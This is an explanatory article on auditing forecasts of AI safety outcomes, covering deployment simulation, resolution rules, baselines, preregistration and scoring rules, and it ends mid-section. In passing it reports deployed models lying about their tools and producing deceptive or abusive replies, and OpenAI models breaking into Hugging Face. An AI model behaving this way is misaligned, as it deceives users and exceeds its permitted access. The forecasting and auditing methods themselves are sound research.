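# Auditing the accuracy and bias of forecasts about AI safety outcomes

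## What are late-stage forecasts about AI safety outcomes?

Before a company releases a large AI model, it tries to estimate how often the model will abuse or mislead its users, whether it has become good enough at hacking to need tighter controls, and whether anyone will come to harm. Independent testers and panels of experts make similar forecasts. As outcomes come in after release, whoever holds the data can check the forecasts against them. In an audit, the auditors compare each forecast with what happened, ideally under rules they fixed beforehand, and check whether the errors are consistently in the same direction.

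In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 would produce harassment, meaning abusive, hostile or threatening content aimed at a person or group. They took past conversations with an older model, GPT-5.2, removed its last reply, had GPT-5.4 write a new one, and used an automated grader to count the harassing replies. This technique, called deployment simulation, gave a forecast of 36.5 per 100,000 replies. When they ran the same grader on about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026, the rate was 63.4 per 100,000.

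The team filed this forecast on 20 April, after the model was released and the two weeks had ended, but says none of its members looked at the results until the next day. Such a forecast is outcome-blinded, meaning that the forecasters fixed it after the event but before they saw the outcome data. For an audit, this is nearly as good as a forecast made in advance. The registration is public, but outsiders cannot verify that nobody saw the results early.

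The measured rate was 1.7 times the forecast. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2, which had produced harassment at a rate of 56.0 per 100,000, would have been more accurate, with an error of about 7 per 100,000 instead of 27. The simulation also showed a slight fall, whereas the real rate rose. Most of the error came from the forecast itself and not from chance in the real-world count. A rate of 63.4 in a sample of that size means about 440 harassing replies, and chance would typically move such a count by only about 20, or 3 per 100,000. A single miss is not enough to establish whether the next forecast will be off in the same direction.

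### What people forecast, and for which decisions

Misbehaviour rates like the one above are the easiest outcomes to check, because a developer can count them. Forecasts of these rates help developers decide whether to release a model or fix it first. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company had already used such simulations to inform mitigations and deployment decisions. For example, its later *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the GPT-5.6 models in July, forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies with the new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged that this did not materially change the model's risk, and released it.

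A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under an older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, but needed stronger safeguards once the model had passed it. Although a model either has the dangerous ability or lacks it, nobody knows which at the time, so the judgement amounts to a forecast of what further testing and real use will reveal.

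Dangerous-capability tests supply the evidence for these judgements, and people can also forecast the test results. A developer that expects its next model to pass a hard hacking test can tighten security before the model is finished. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI agents can complete, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities such as cyberattack. These outside evaluators estimate what models can do now or will soon be able to do, which helps developers choose safeguards and governments prepare.

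Late-stage forecasts are about incidents and harms, which come last in the chain and are the hardest to count. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models including GPT-5.6 Sol broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know of the break-in until a week later (Fortune, 2026). During that week, a forecast of "no serious incident this month" would have looked correct. Some late-stage forecasts come from expert panels, which may include superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The panels' forecasts mostly serve people who must plan without access to the models, such as legislators and funders.

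European rules have begun to require some of this forecasting. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits each company that signs the EU's code to sort the risks from its models into tiers and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company must give its assumptions and uncertainties, and it may draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other companies. A taskforce of signatories has since discussed how to combine company estimates into one industry-wide view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The code's clause on timelines contains no rule for scoring an estimate once the date has passed.

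### Late-stage and long-range forecasts

A late-stage forecast concerns a system that is largely finished and an outcome that is due within weeks or months. Long-range forecasts, such as the year when AI will be able to do most office work or the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century, concern systems that do not exist yet. The EU timelines can be either late-stage or long-range, depending on how near the next tier is.

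On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. OpenAI based this forecast on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. In response, it expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as it told Axios for *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) declared that the model did meet the threshold. This means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step.

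Late-stage forecasts are useful to auditors because they can be checked quickly and because the forecaster has tested the actual system, or something close to it. A wrong forecast therefore suggests a fault in the tests or in how people interpreted them, whereas an error in a forecast about 2040 could come from any step in the forecaster's reasoning.

Late-stage forecasts have two serious drawbacks. Few have a known outcome, since each needs a new model and a developer willing to publish numbers, and some become useless before anyone checks them. For example, OpenAI published simulation-based estimates for GPT-5.5, the model between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. In July it conceded that it could not fairly compare them with the rates it later measured, because it had changed its simulation pipeline too much after publishing the estimates.

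The forecaster also often controls the outcome data. OpenAI wrote the GPT-5.4 forecast, held the private conversation data, built the grader and published the result. With Astra, it both raised the possibility and judged it. The figures may still be right, and OpenAI did publish the unflattering ones, but outsiders checking the forecasts for bias have to use data that the forecaster selected. Regulators have shown some interest in this problem. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at a meeting in July 2026 the European Commission's AI Office discussed how information on real-world use could support monitoring after release.

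### The forms a forecast takes

How well an auditor can check a forecast depends a good deal on its form. A rate is the most convenient, because the outcome is a number on the same scale. OpenAI forecast in July that its graders would mark 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol as harassment. Anyone with the later count can compute the error, so long as the definition of harassment and the grader have stayed the same. (For the same reason it would be rash to set 8.6 beside the 63.4 for GPT-5.4 and conclude that harassment has fallen to a seventh.)

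A forecast of "a 20% chance that this model will pass the hacking test" is compatible with the model either passing or failing. Auditors therefore need a collection of such forecasts to tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low.

Dates and ranges are common where a company must plan ahead. The EU code allows both time ranges and full probability distributions, which spread the probability over many possible dates. METR (2025) has published a sample safety framework for companies to adapt, with a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". A range is of little use without a stated confidence. An auditor can't properly count a miss against "between March and December" without knowing whether the forecaster thought it nearly certain or only slightly more likely than not.

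Vague wording leaves an auditor with almost nothing to score. "Cannot rule out" fits a probability of 5% about as well as one of 80%, so the Astra statement of 7 August could hardly have turned out false. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote of preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold, which sounds a little more worried but doesn't show how much more. "Low risk" and "sufficiently far away" have the same weakness. Phrases like these can still trigger action, and the August statement did lead to real precautions. Since February 2026, though, Anthropic has committed itself to publishing Risk Reports that quantify the risk across its deployed models.

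### Bias, noise and calibration

Suppose a woman tells a colleague every morning that her drive to work will take 30 minutes. One week it takes 36, 34, 41, 35 and 39 minutes, so her guess is too low every day, by 7 minutes on average. That steady part of the error is bias, and it would recur next week if she kept guessing the same way. The day-to-day variation, such as the difference between a 34-minute drive and a 41-minute one, is noise, which here comes from traffic. If her guesses also varied with her mood, her own judgement would add more noise. Averaging over many mornings tends to cancel the noise but not the bias.

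She could instead give a probability, saying each morning that she has a 20% chance of being late. If she is late on about 20 of the next 100 mornings, she is well calibrated, meaning that events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. If she is late on 45, her probabilities are much too low, though her colleague could not have proved her wrong on any single morning.

A single miss, like the one for GPT-5.4, could come from either bias or noise. But Williams and colleagues also ran their simulation retrospectively for two earlier models, and got harassment rates of 38.6 and 29.2 where the measured rates were 70.4 and 56.0. All three estimates are a little over half the measured rate, which looks much more like bias than noise. However, these are only three runs of closely related simulations on one behaviour, and the underestimation may not extend to other behaviours.

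The direction of a bias matters because people act on the forecast. Suppose a developer will not release a model with a harassment rate above 50 per 100,000 (an invented limit). It would approve a model with a forecast rate of 36.5, even if the measured rate turned out to be 63.4. A noisy forecast without bias would sometimes lead to this mistake and sometimes to the opposite one. A forecast that is always about half the true rate would lead to the same mistake with every borderline model, and users would get too few safeguards each time. The stakes are higher with dangerous capabilities. After OpenAI thought that Astra might be Critical, it imposed encryption, stricter isolation and constant monitoring on work inside the company. If it had underestimated Astra, it would have kept running it under protections meant for a weaker model.

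Consistent overestimates also do harm, though less visibly. OpenAI acknowledged that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol can get in the way of harmless users, and argued that broad access helps defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. If that is right, a delay based on an inflated forecast harms security as well as costing money. Overestimates can also make readers doubt later warnings. OpenAI noted of its own simulations that when a method is known to produce even occasional large errors, a forecast of a sharp rise in some bad behaviour leaves people wondering whether the rise is real or an artefact. If a method overestimates the risk at every release, its readers may have stopped acting on its warnings by the time one is correct.

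## How is a retrospective audit carried out?

Suppose a company releases a new chatbot on 1 March, and its safety report says "we expect modest increases in deceptive behaviour". In June, an outside auditor wants to know whether that forecast was right, and whether the company tends to make its models look safer than they turn out to be. She first has to list the company's forecasts, recover their wording and dates, set the rules for deciding their outcomes, choose baselines, and freeze her scoring code and statistical tests. Then someone other than the forecaster has to decide the outcomes, after which she scores the forecasts and publishes everything, including misses and corrections. The order matters because most ways of reaching a flattering result involve making a choice after seeing the outcome.

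### Listing the forecasts

The auditor goes through everything the company published before the release, such as the safety report, blog posts and interviews, and lists every statement about what would happen. Say she finds 14. The company's own review, a blog post in May, mentioned only three, all of which had come true. This step usually fails because people recall the forecasts that turned out strikingly well or badly, which biases the sample before anyone has scored anything. The list should also include statements too vague to score. Otherwise a company could improve its record by being vague about whatever it is least sure of.

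Even with a complete record, people can disagree about which forecasts count. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, responded to a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts about AI were "near chance", or about as good as a coin toss. It said this result could come only from a small subset of its questions or from a questionable premise. Metaculus was defending its own record, but outsiders can check such a reply when the full list of questions is public.

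Next the auditor needs the exact words and date of each forecast, preferably from an archived copy, since companies edit their reports. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) on 5 March and updated one section on 24 April. A forecast can also have more than one version. The card's estimate for harassment works out at 46.6 per 100,000 replies, but Williams and colleagues filed a forecast of 36.5 in April. The measured rate was 63.4, which is closer to the March figure, so an auditor free to choose between versions could make the method look better or worse. The March figure is the relevant one for judging the decision to release, because the April one did not exist yet.

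### Turning a sentence into a scoreable forecast

A forecast of "modest increases in deceptive behaviour" doesn't specify which behaviours count, in whose conversations, over what period, compared with what, or how large a modest increase can be. The auditor fills these gaps by writing a resolution rule, which defines which observations will count as which outcome.

Most of the gaps are easy to fill. The company lists three deceptive behaviours elsewhere in its report: claiming to have finished work, inventing the results of a web search, and hiding doubts. Its automated grader for these behaviours flagged 40 of every 100,000 replies from the previous model. The auditor will therefore run the same grader on a random sample of replies from the second and third weeks after release, and compare the rate with 40 per 100,000.

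The word "modest" is harder to interpret. It could mean a proportional increase of up to half, which gives a range of 40 to 60 deceptive replies per 100,000. It could also mean an absolute increase of up to one deceptive reply per thousand, which gives a range of 40 to 140. Both are ordinary uses of the word, and more data on the chatbot would not settle which one to apply. The measured rate is 84, more than double the starting rate, so the company made a serious underestimate on the proportional reading. It was right on the absolute reading, because users saw only one extra deceptive reply in about 2,300.

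The auditor can use other evidence to choose a reading, as long as she chooses before she sees the count. If another table in the report describes a rise from 20 to 28 as "modest", that favours the proportional reading. She could ask the company what it meant, but by June its staff may know which answer would suit them. Or she could ask several people who don't know the outcome to pick a reading independently. If they disagree, she should record the forecast as ambiguous and report both verdicts.

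Safety reports contain forecasts that are worded too loosely to be clearly scored as right or wrong. In March OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.4 was "unlikely to produce very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behavior". Williams and colleagues later found that the rate at which the model lied about its tools had risen from 65 to about 207 per 100,000, while nine of the 20 behaviours they tracked had changed by a factor of less than 1.5. A reader could call the tripling of one behaviour very significant, or could take the forecast to be about misbehaviour overall.

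A forecast that something will not happen also needs a rule for what would count against it. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT above a rate of about 3 in 100,000. To count against the forecast, a behaviour had to fall outside their existing list under a written rubric and appear at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000. A behaviour right at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Even with ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one through sampling chance is at most 5%. This calculation assumes that the search finds every behaviour that appears at least ten times, which is a high standard for an automated search.

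Careful wording does not prevent every dispute. *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario of AI progress, predicted no more incidents in real use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. A footnote limited this to behaviour that users had not encouraged. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because users had goaded it and partly unprompted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, left it unclear whether the incident should count. The group also found an error in a graph it had published with the scenario. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 0.66 times as fast as the published line showed, but 1.04 times as fast as the line the model should have produced. Strictly, an audit scores what was published, though the intended line is better evidence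 of how good the model was.

### Choosing baselines

A baseline shows how well someone could have done with little effort. For the fictitious chatbot, the simplest baseline is to predict that the rate will stay at the previous model's 40 per 100,000. If the model before that had a rate of 30, a second baseline is to continue the trend and predict 50.

To compare the company's forecast with these baselines, the auditor needs a single number, so she takes the middle of the range. On the proportional reading this is 50, which misses the outcome of 84 by 34. That is better than assuming no change, which misses by 44, but no better than continuing the trend, which also misses by 34. On the absolute reading the middle is 90, which misses by 6 and beats both baselines by a wide margin. The ambiguity in "modest" therefore affects this comparison as well as the verdict.

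A weak baseline makes any forecaster look good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. As individuals, they were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, but they failed to beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the trend. They would have looked much better if they had been compared only with the public. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. An auditor should expect such rules to do well when two successive models behave alike, too.

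An audit must also compare the forecast and its baselines on the same questions. Besides a "no change" baseline, Williams and colleagues used one based on OpenAI's scores on prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They converted these scores into expected real-world rates using the record of three earlier models. They could do this for only nine of their 20 behaviours, so they compared the forecasts with this baseline on those nine. A baseline may use only what people knew at the time of the forecast. OpenAI warns in its card that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the figures published at launch, so it is wise to save the baseline figure with the forecast.

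### Preregistration and blinding

The auditor should now preregister her plan, which means depositing the forecasts, rules, baselines, code and statistical tests in a public registry before seeing the results. This creates a dated file that anyone can compare with the finished audit.

Freezing matters because an audit involves many small choices that seem harmless but can change the result. Suppose the fictitious chatbot's rate was 58 in its second week and 110 in its third. The average is 84, but an auditor who had already seen these figures could find a reason to exclude the third week, and the company would then be right on both readings of "modest". How to combine results is another such choice. The AI Futures Project estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace when it averaged over categories. When it averaged over individual predictions,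 seven of which were about computing power, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. It published all three figures and explained its preference, so readers can judge for themselves.

A forecast can be registered after the event and still be outcome-blinded, as long as the forecaster doesn't know the outcome. The Center for Open Science's *Future-proof your research. Preregister your next study* lists four situations in which a study can be preregistered: the data do not exist yet; they exist but nobody has observed them; others have seen them but the researchers have not; or the researchers have access to them but have not run the relevant analysis. The April forecast for GPT-5.4 seems closest to the third. Williams and colleagues filed it late because they had improved their simulation after the release. A forecast like this can test a method fairly, but it can't show how good the information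 was when the company decided to release the model.

The protection also gets weaker from the first of these situations to the last. Once an event has happened, hints about it spread through complaints, news stories and office conversation. Marjan Bakker, a methodologist at Tilburg University, warns that prior knowledge of a dataset can bias both hypotheses and analyses. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026), a study from outside AI safety, is unusually open about this risk. All five price jumps in its test period had happened, and the prices were public, before the researchers first froze their plan. The study states that neither the first author nor the software had read those prices, and that the only evidence for this is the researchers' own records.

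Technical tools can prove when a plan existed, but not what its authors had seen by then. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of forecasts of carbon emissions from electricity, digitally signed its code and recorded the date in Bitcoin's public ledger. It also numbered all 12 departures from its plan, the last four of which came after the freeze. Another problem was that the AI models being tested might have seen the answers in their training data. As a check, the study set aside dates after the release of one of the models, but there were too few for a strong test.

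The strictest design is to register the method before the thing to be measured exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) uses this design against p-hacking, the practice of trying out analyses until one gives a significant result. The study developed its method on 14 existing models, registered it on 25 March 2026, and then applied it to six models released later. It also fixed in advance which future models would qualify and treated the first as the main test, which ruled out picking the model with the best result. A developer could do the same by registering its forecasting method now for a model it plans to release next year.

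### Measuring the outcome with the same instrument

A forecast of what a grader will count can only be compared with a count by the same grader. Suppose the fictitious company improved its grader in April, so the 40 came from the old version and the 84 from the new one. The auditor runs the new grader on stored conversations with the previous model and gets 70, which means most of the apparent increase came from the change of grader. With the new grader used for both models, the increase is from 70 to 84, or a fifth, and the forecast was right on both readings.

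The cleanest remedy is to keep the old grader and run it on the new conversations, as Williams and colleagues did. An automated grader is an AI model, so an auditor has to freeze the model version as well as the instructions. If the old grader is gone, she can run the new one on the old conversations, as in the example. When OpenAI's graders changed after GPT-5 launched, Williams and colleagues recomputed GPT-5's scores on the older test prompts to make them comparable with later scores. The AI Futures Project similarly adjusted its calculation after METR revised its tasks.

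Changes to the answer key have the same effect. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a preregistered study, includes two versions of the correct answers for the same documents, because revising the answers can change the ranking even when the models stay the same. Results also depend on the stage at which replies are measured. OpenAI's March estimates covered the model's replies before any other safety system had acted on them, and the company expected lower rates in actual use. An auditor who compared those estimates with what users saw might wrongly conclude that an accurate forecast was too high.

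Developers sometimes withdraw a test before a forecast about it can be scored. OpenAI announced in its GPT-5.4 card that it would drop two tests of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning until it had fixed mismatches in the grading. If someone had forecast the next model's score on those tests, the auditor would have to report the forecast as void, because quietly deleting it would bring back the problem of selective lists. Freezing the grader makes two scores comparable, but both can still be wrong, since a frozen grader may not recognise new forms of deception.

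### Settling, scoring and publishing

Whoever settles the outcomes needs the resolution rules and the data, and ideally does not know what the forecaster predicted. The result is a verdict or a measured rate for each forecast. This step is most likely to fail when forecasters settle their own forecasts, because they tend to decide borderline cases in their own favour. Full independence is hard to achieve for misbehaviour rates because the conversations are private. Outsiders can replay WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, through a new model to forecast its rates. When Williams and colleagues tried this, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Calculating those errors still required OpenAI's private data on the outcomes.

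If the earlier steps went well, the auditor scores the forecasts by running the frozen script. The script should preserve the direction of each error, since absolute errors cannot reveal a bias. Before scoring, the auditor should also check whether her sample could give a clear answer. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* did this by replaying old forecasts in 64-day windows. In a later version of this exercise, one of the paper's hypotheses met its criterion in only 23% of the windows and was inconclusive in the rest.

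The published audit should report every planned result. The Center for Open Science gives the example of a researcher who runs 100 tests and gets five significant results, about what chance alone would produce. A paper that discussed only those five would badly mislead its readers. Auditors may change their plans as long as they list the changes and label later analyses as unplanned. They should be equally open about corrections. Williams and colleagues, for example, found two errors after seeing the outcomes, both of which had favoured their own method, and published both the original and the corrected results.

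### Chan's proposal for testing forecasters

A retrospective auditor has to work with whatever the company happened to write down. In April 2024, GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, published Alan Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, which proposed asking developers for forecasts that could be scored. Chan was concerned that a model is used in far more varied situations than it is tested in, so test results are only as useful as the developer's understanding of how they carry over to actual use.

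In his main example, a developer needs a regulator's approval to release a risky model and submits its own test results. The regulator builds a new set of similar tests with more varied inputs. It describes each test in detail to the developer's staff, who are supervised so that they cannot run the tests, and asks them to predict whether the model will succeed, yes or no. It then compares the predictions with the actual results. A developer that is right only about half the time probably does not understand its model well, and the regulator could demand more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

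One half can be too low a yardstick. If the model fails nine tests in ten, someone who always predicts failure will be right 90% of the time without understanding the model. Chan also suggests a better yardstick, a control group who know only basic facts such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. The developer's predictions should at least be more accurate than theirs.

Chan recognised that underestimating a dangerous ability may do more harm than overestimating it. But if the regulator punishes underestimates more heavily, developers will learn to exaggerate. He suggests either judging the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the forecast itself, or looking for consistent overestimation across many rounds and penalising it.

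He raises two objections to the whole idea. First, a regulator that doubts a developer's tests could run more tests instead of asking anyone to predict the results. Second, if everyone predicts equally badly, the scores will not help distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. The first objection seems weaker to me for late-stage forecasts, because no test before release can fully reproduce what millions of users will do.

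Developers and researchers have taken up parts of the proposal. Williams and colleagues, whose method OpenAI now uses before releases, cite Chan for the idea that predicting a model's behaviour is a natural measure of understanding. Their study goes further than Chan in one respect by comparing forecasts with real use instead of with more tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI tests, includes items on publicly registering the protocol and recording the expected result against a baseline before the test begins. None of these involves a supervised setting, an outside judge or a regulator who acts on the score.

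### Auditing probabilities, rates and scenarios

An audit of probabilistic forecasts can measure calibration once enough outcomes are known. Outsiders can often determine the outcomes from public sources, but the wait can be long. At the time of its report, the Forecasting Research Institute had outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament.

Rates give more information per forecast because each error has a size and a direction, and the auditor can start to see a bias after a few releases. But the auditor learns only about behaviours that somebody chose to count.

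A narrative scenario, such as *AI 2027*, makes many connected claims about how events will unfold. Auditors can estimate whether events are moving faster or slower than in the scenario, and whether they are moving in the same direction. They can't measure calibration unless the claims come with probabilities, and their results depend heavily on how generously they read each sentence. Some claims are also too easy to get right. For example, the AI Futures Project conceded that its description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when it published the scenario.

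### A checklist for reading an audit

- Does the audit cover every forecast, and how many did the auditors leave out as too vague or void?
- Can a reader see the original wording and date of each one?
- Who decided what the vague words meant, and had they seen the outcome?
- Would "no change" or a continued trend have done as well?
- Is there outside proof of when the authors froze the plan, and does anything besides their word show that they had not seen the results?
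- Did the same version of the same grader produce both the forecast and the outcome?
- Who held the outcome data, and who settled the borderline cases?
- Do the auditors report their misses and changes of plan, with results before and after each correction?

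## What do the scores for accuracy and calibration measure?

Suppose three people forecast whether a new model will pass each of ten hacking tests, and it passes two. Ann gave the model a 20% chance of passing each test, and Ben gave it 50%. Carla gave it 80% on the two tests it passed and 5% on the other eight. Carla clearly did best, but an auditor needs to measure how much better she did and identify what each forecaster got wrong.

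### Scoring a probability

The usual choice for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible. Each of the two passes adds (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 to Ann's total, and each of the eight failures adds 0.04, so her average is 0.16. Ben scores 0.25, as does anyone who always says 50%, and Carla scores 0.01.

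Squaring the error gives forecasters the best expected score when they state the probability they believe. If Ann believes that a test has a 20% chance of a pass but states some other probability p, she should expect a score of 0.2(1 − p)² + 0.8p². This equals (p − 0.2)² + 0.16, which is lowest when p is 0.2. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. The absolute difference between p and o is not a proper scoring rule. Ann's expected score would then be 0.2 + 0.6p, so she would do best to say 0%. A regulator who scored a developer this way would encourage it to state 0% for every danger it thought less than 50% likely.

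Counting how often a forecaster lands on the right side of 50% has a milder flaw, because a forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance expects the same score from saying 1%, 20% or 49%. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) therefore classifies this rule as proper but not strictly proper.

The logarithmic score is strictly proper, like the Brier score. For a forecast with probability p, it is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not, averaged over the forecasts. Ann gets 0.50, Ben 0.69 and Carla 0.09, so the ranking is the same as under the Brier score. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a developer gives a serious incident a 1% chance and it happens, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic score is 4.6. If the developer had said 0.01%, the Brier score would hardly change, but the logarithmic score would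 double to 9.2. If the developer had said 0%, the logarithmic score would be infinite.

The Brier score is adequate for most capability tests and panel questions, and it is easier to explain than the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is better for rare, severe incidents, where the difference between one chance in 100 and one in 10,000 might determine which safeguards a company builds. However, a single confident miss under the logarithmic score can determine the result of the whole audit, so the auditor should decide in advance how to score forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

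### Calibration and discrimination

Ann was perfectly calibrated, since she said 20% and 20% of the events happened. But her forecasts would not have helped a security team decide which of the ten abilities to prepare for. Carla's forecasts would have helped, because she gave higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't. This property is called discrimination. Ben's forecasts had no discrimination and were badly calibrated.

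In 1973 Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, published a way to split the Brier score into parts that show these differences. The auditor groups the forecasts by their stated probability and computes:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(pₖ − fₖ)²
- Resolution = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(fₖ − f)²
- Uncertainty = f(1 − f)

Group k contains nₖ forecasts with probability pₖ, and a share fₖ of their events happened. Across all groups, the share is f, which is 0.2 here. The reliability term measures miscalibration, so a low value is good despite its name. High resolution is good because it means the share of events that happened differed greatly between groups. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so it is the same for all three forecasters.

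| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Carla | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Carla's ten forecasts are far too few to show that she was miscalibrated. Her reliability is 0.01 because all of her 80% events happened and none of her 5% events did, which could mean that she was slightly too cautious. But even if 80% and 5% were exactly the right probabilities, and the tests were independent, this result would come up 42% of the time (0.8² × 0.95⁸).

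Murphy's split is exact only if all the forecasts in a group have the same probability. Real forecasters give probabilities like 17%, 22% and 31%, and if an auditor groups these together, the parts no longer add up to the score. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this problem by using the data to form the groups. They sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and merge neighbours wherever events with a higher stated probability happened less often. They then replace each forecast with the share of events that happened in its group, and measure miscalibration by how much this improves the score. The method works with any proper score. According to *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023), it gives the same parts as Murphy's if each distinct probability forms its own group and events never become rarer as the stated probability rises. Ann's, Ben's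 and Carla's forecasts all meet these conditions.

### Reliability diagrams and small samples

A reliability diagram shows how well calibrated a forecaster is. The auditor sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots the share of events in each bin that happened against the average stated probability. A well-calibrated forecaster's points should lie close to the diagonal.

When there are few forecasts, the look of a calibration diagram depends heavily on how they are grouped into bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew diagrams for 86 daily forecasts of rain in Niamey, the capital of Niger, using nine, ten and eleven bins of equal width. The three diagrams looked drastically different. Few audits of AI forecasts have as many as 86 resolved yes-or-no questions.

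Small samples also make well-calibrated forecasters look poorly calibrated. Suppose a bin holds ten independent forecasts of 20%, all of them correct probabilities. The chance that exactly two of the events happen is only 30%, and the observed share will differ from 20% by almost 10 percentage points on average. An auditor who averages the sizes of these gaps over all the bins will therefore find a calibration error even if the true error is zero, because gaps above and below the diagonal don't cancel. With 1,000 forecasts in the bin, the average gap would be about one point.

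Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating a perfectly calibrated forecaster, with confidence levels modelled on those of an image-recognition system. They drew 200 forecasts, sorted them into 15 bins of equal width, measured the calibration error, and repeated this a million times. The measured error was consistently large, although the true error was zero. Across their simulations, the measure overstated error most for perfectly calibrated forecasters.

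*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) warns that calibration error can be overstated by different amounts for different models, which makes comparisons less reliable. A forecaster who uses many different probabilities has fewer forecasts in each bin, and so can look worse calibrated than one who always says 20%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that more accurate models could seem either better or worse calibrated than less accurate ones, depending on bin size.

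One remedy is to add consistency bars, which show how far the points would stray by chance if the forecaster were perfectly calibrated. The auditor takes the stated probabilities as correct, simulates the outcomes many times, and marks the range that covers, say, 90% of the results. For ten forecasts of 20%, the bar runs from 0% to 40%, so anything from zero to four events is unsurprising. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses such bands by default because most readers want to know whether a gap from the diagonal could be luck. The usual calculation assumes that the forecasts are independent, or at least interchangeable. Ten forecasts about one model may not meet this assumption, since a model that is generally stronger than expected will pass several tests at once, and the bars are then too narrow.

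Using fewer bins, with more forecasts in each, also helps. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias when bins held equal numbers of forecasts than when they had equal widths, and even less after subtracting an estimate of the bias. *V-ECE* (2026) instead estimates the forecaster's miscalibration on some of the forecasts and measures it on the rest. A poor estimate then makes the error look too small rather than too large, which is a safer mistake if the auditor is about to accuse someone. But if an audit has only 20 outcomes, splitting them in half leaves very few for each step.

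With so few outcomes, it is often best to use no bins. The Brier and logarithmic scores don't need them, and neither does calibration-in-the-large, which is the average stated probability minus the share of events that happened. It is 0 for Ann and Carla, whose forecasts both average 20%, and 30 percentage points too high for Ben. Its sign shows whether forecasts were too high or too low on average, so it is a natural first check for bias. But opposite errors can cancel. Someone who gave 0% to both tests the model passed and 25% to the eight it failed would also average 20%, despite getting the order backwards. These errors don't cancel in the Brier score, which would be 0.25.

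### Skill and the difficulty of the questions

Carla's 0.01 looks superb. Yet someone could get the same score by listing 100 possible incidents, giving each a 1% chance, and seeing one of them happen. That forecaster has merely noticed that incidents are rare. A raw Brier score therefore means little until the auditor knows how hard the questions were, and a skill score is the usual way to take account of this:

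Skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

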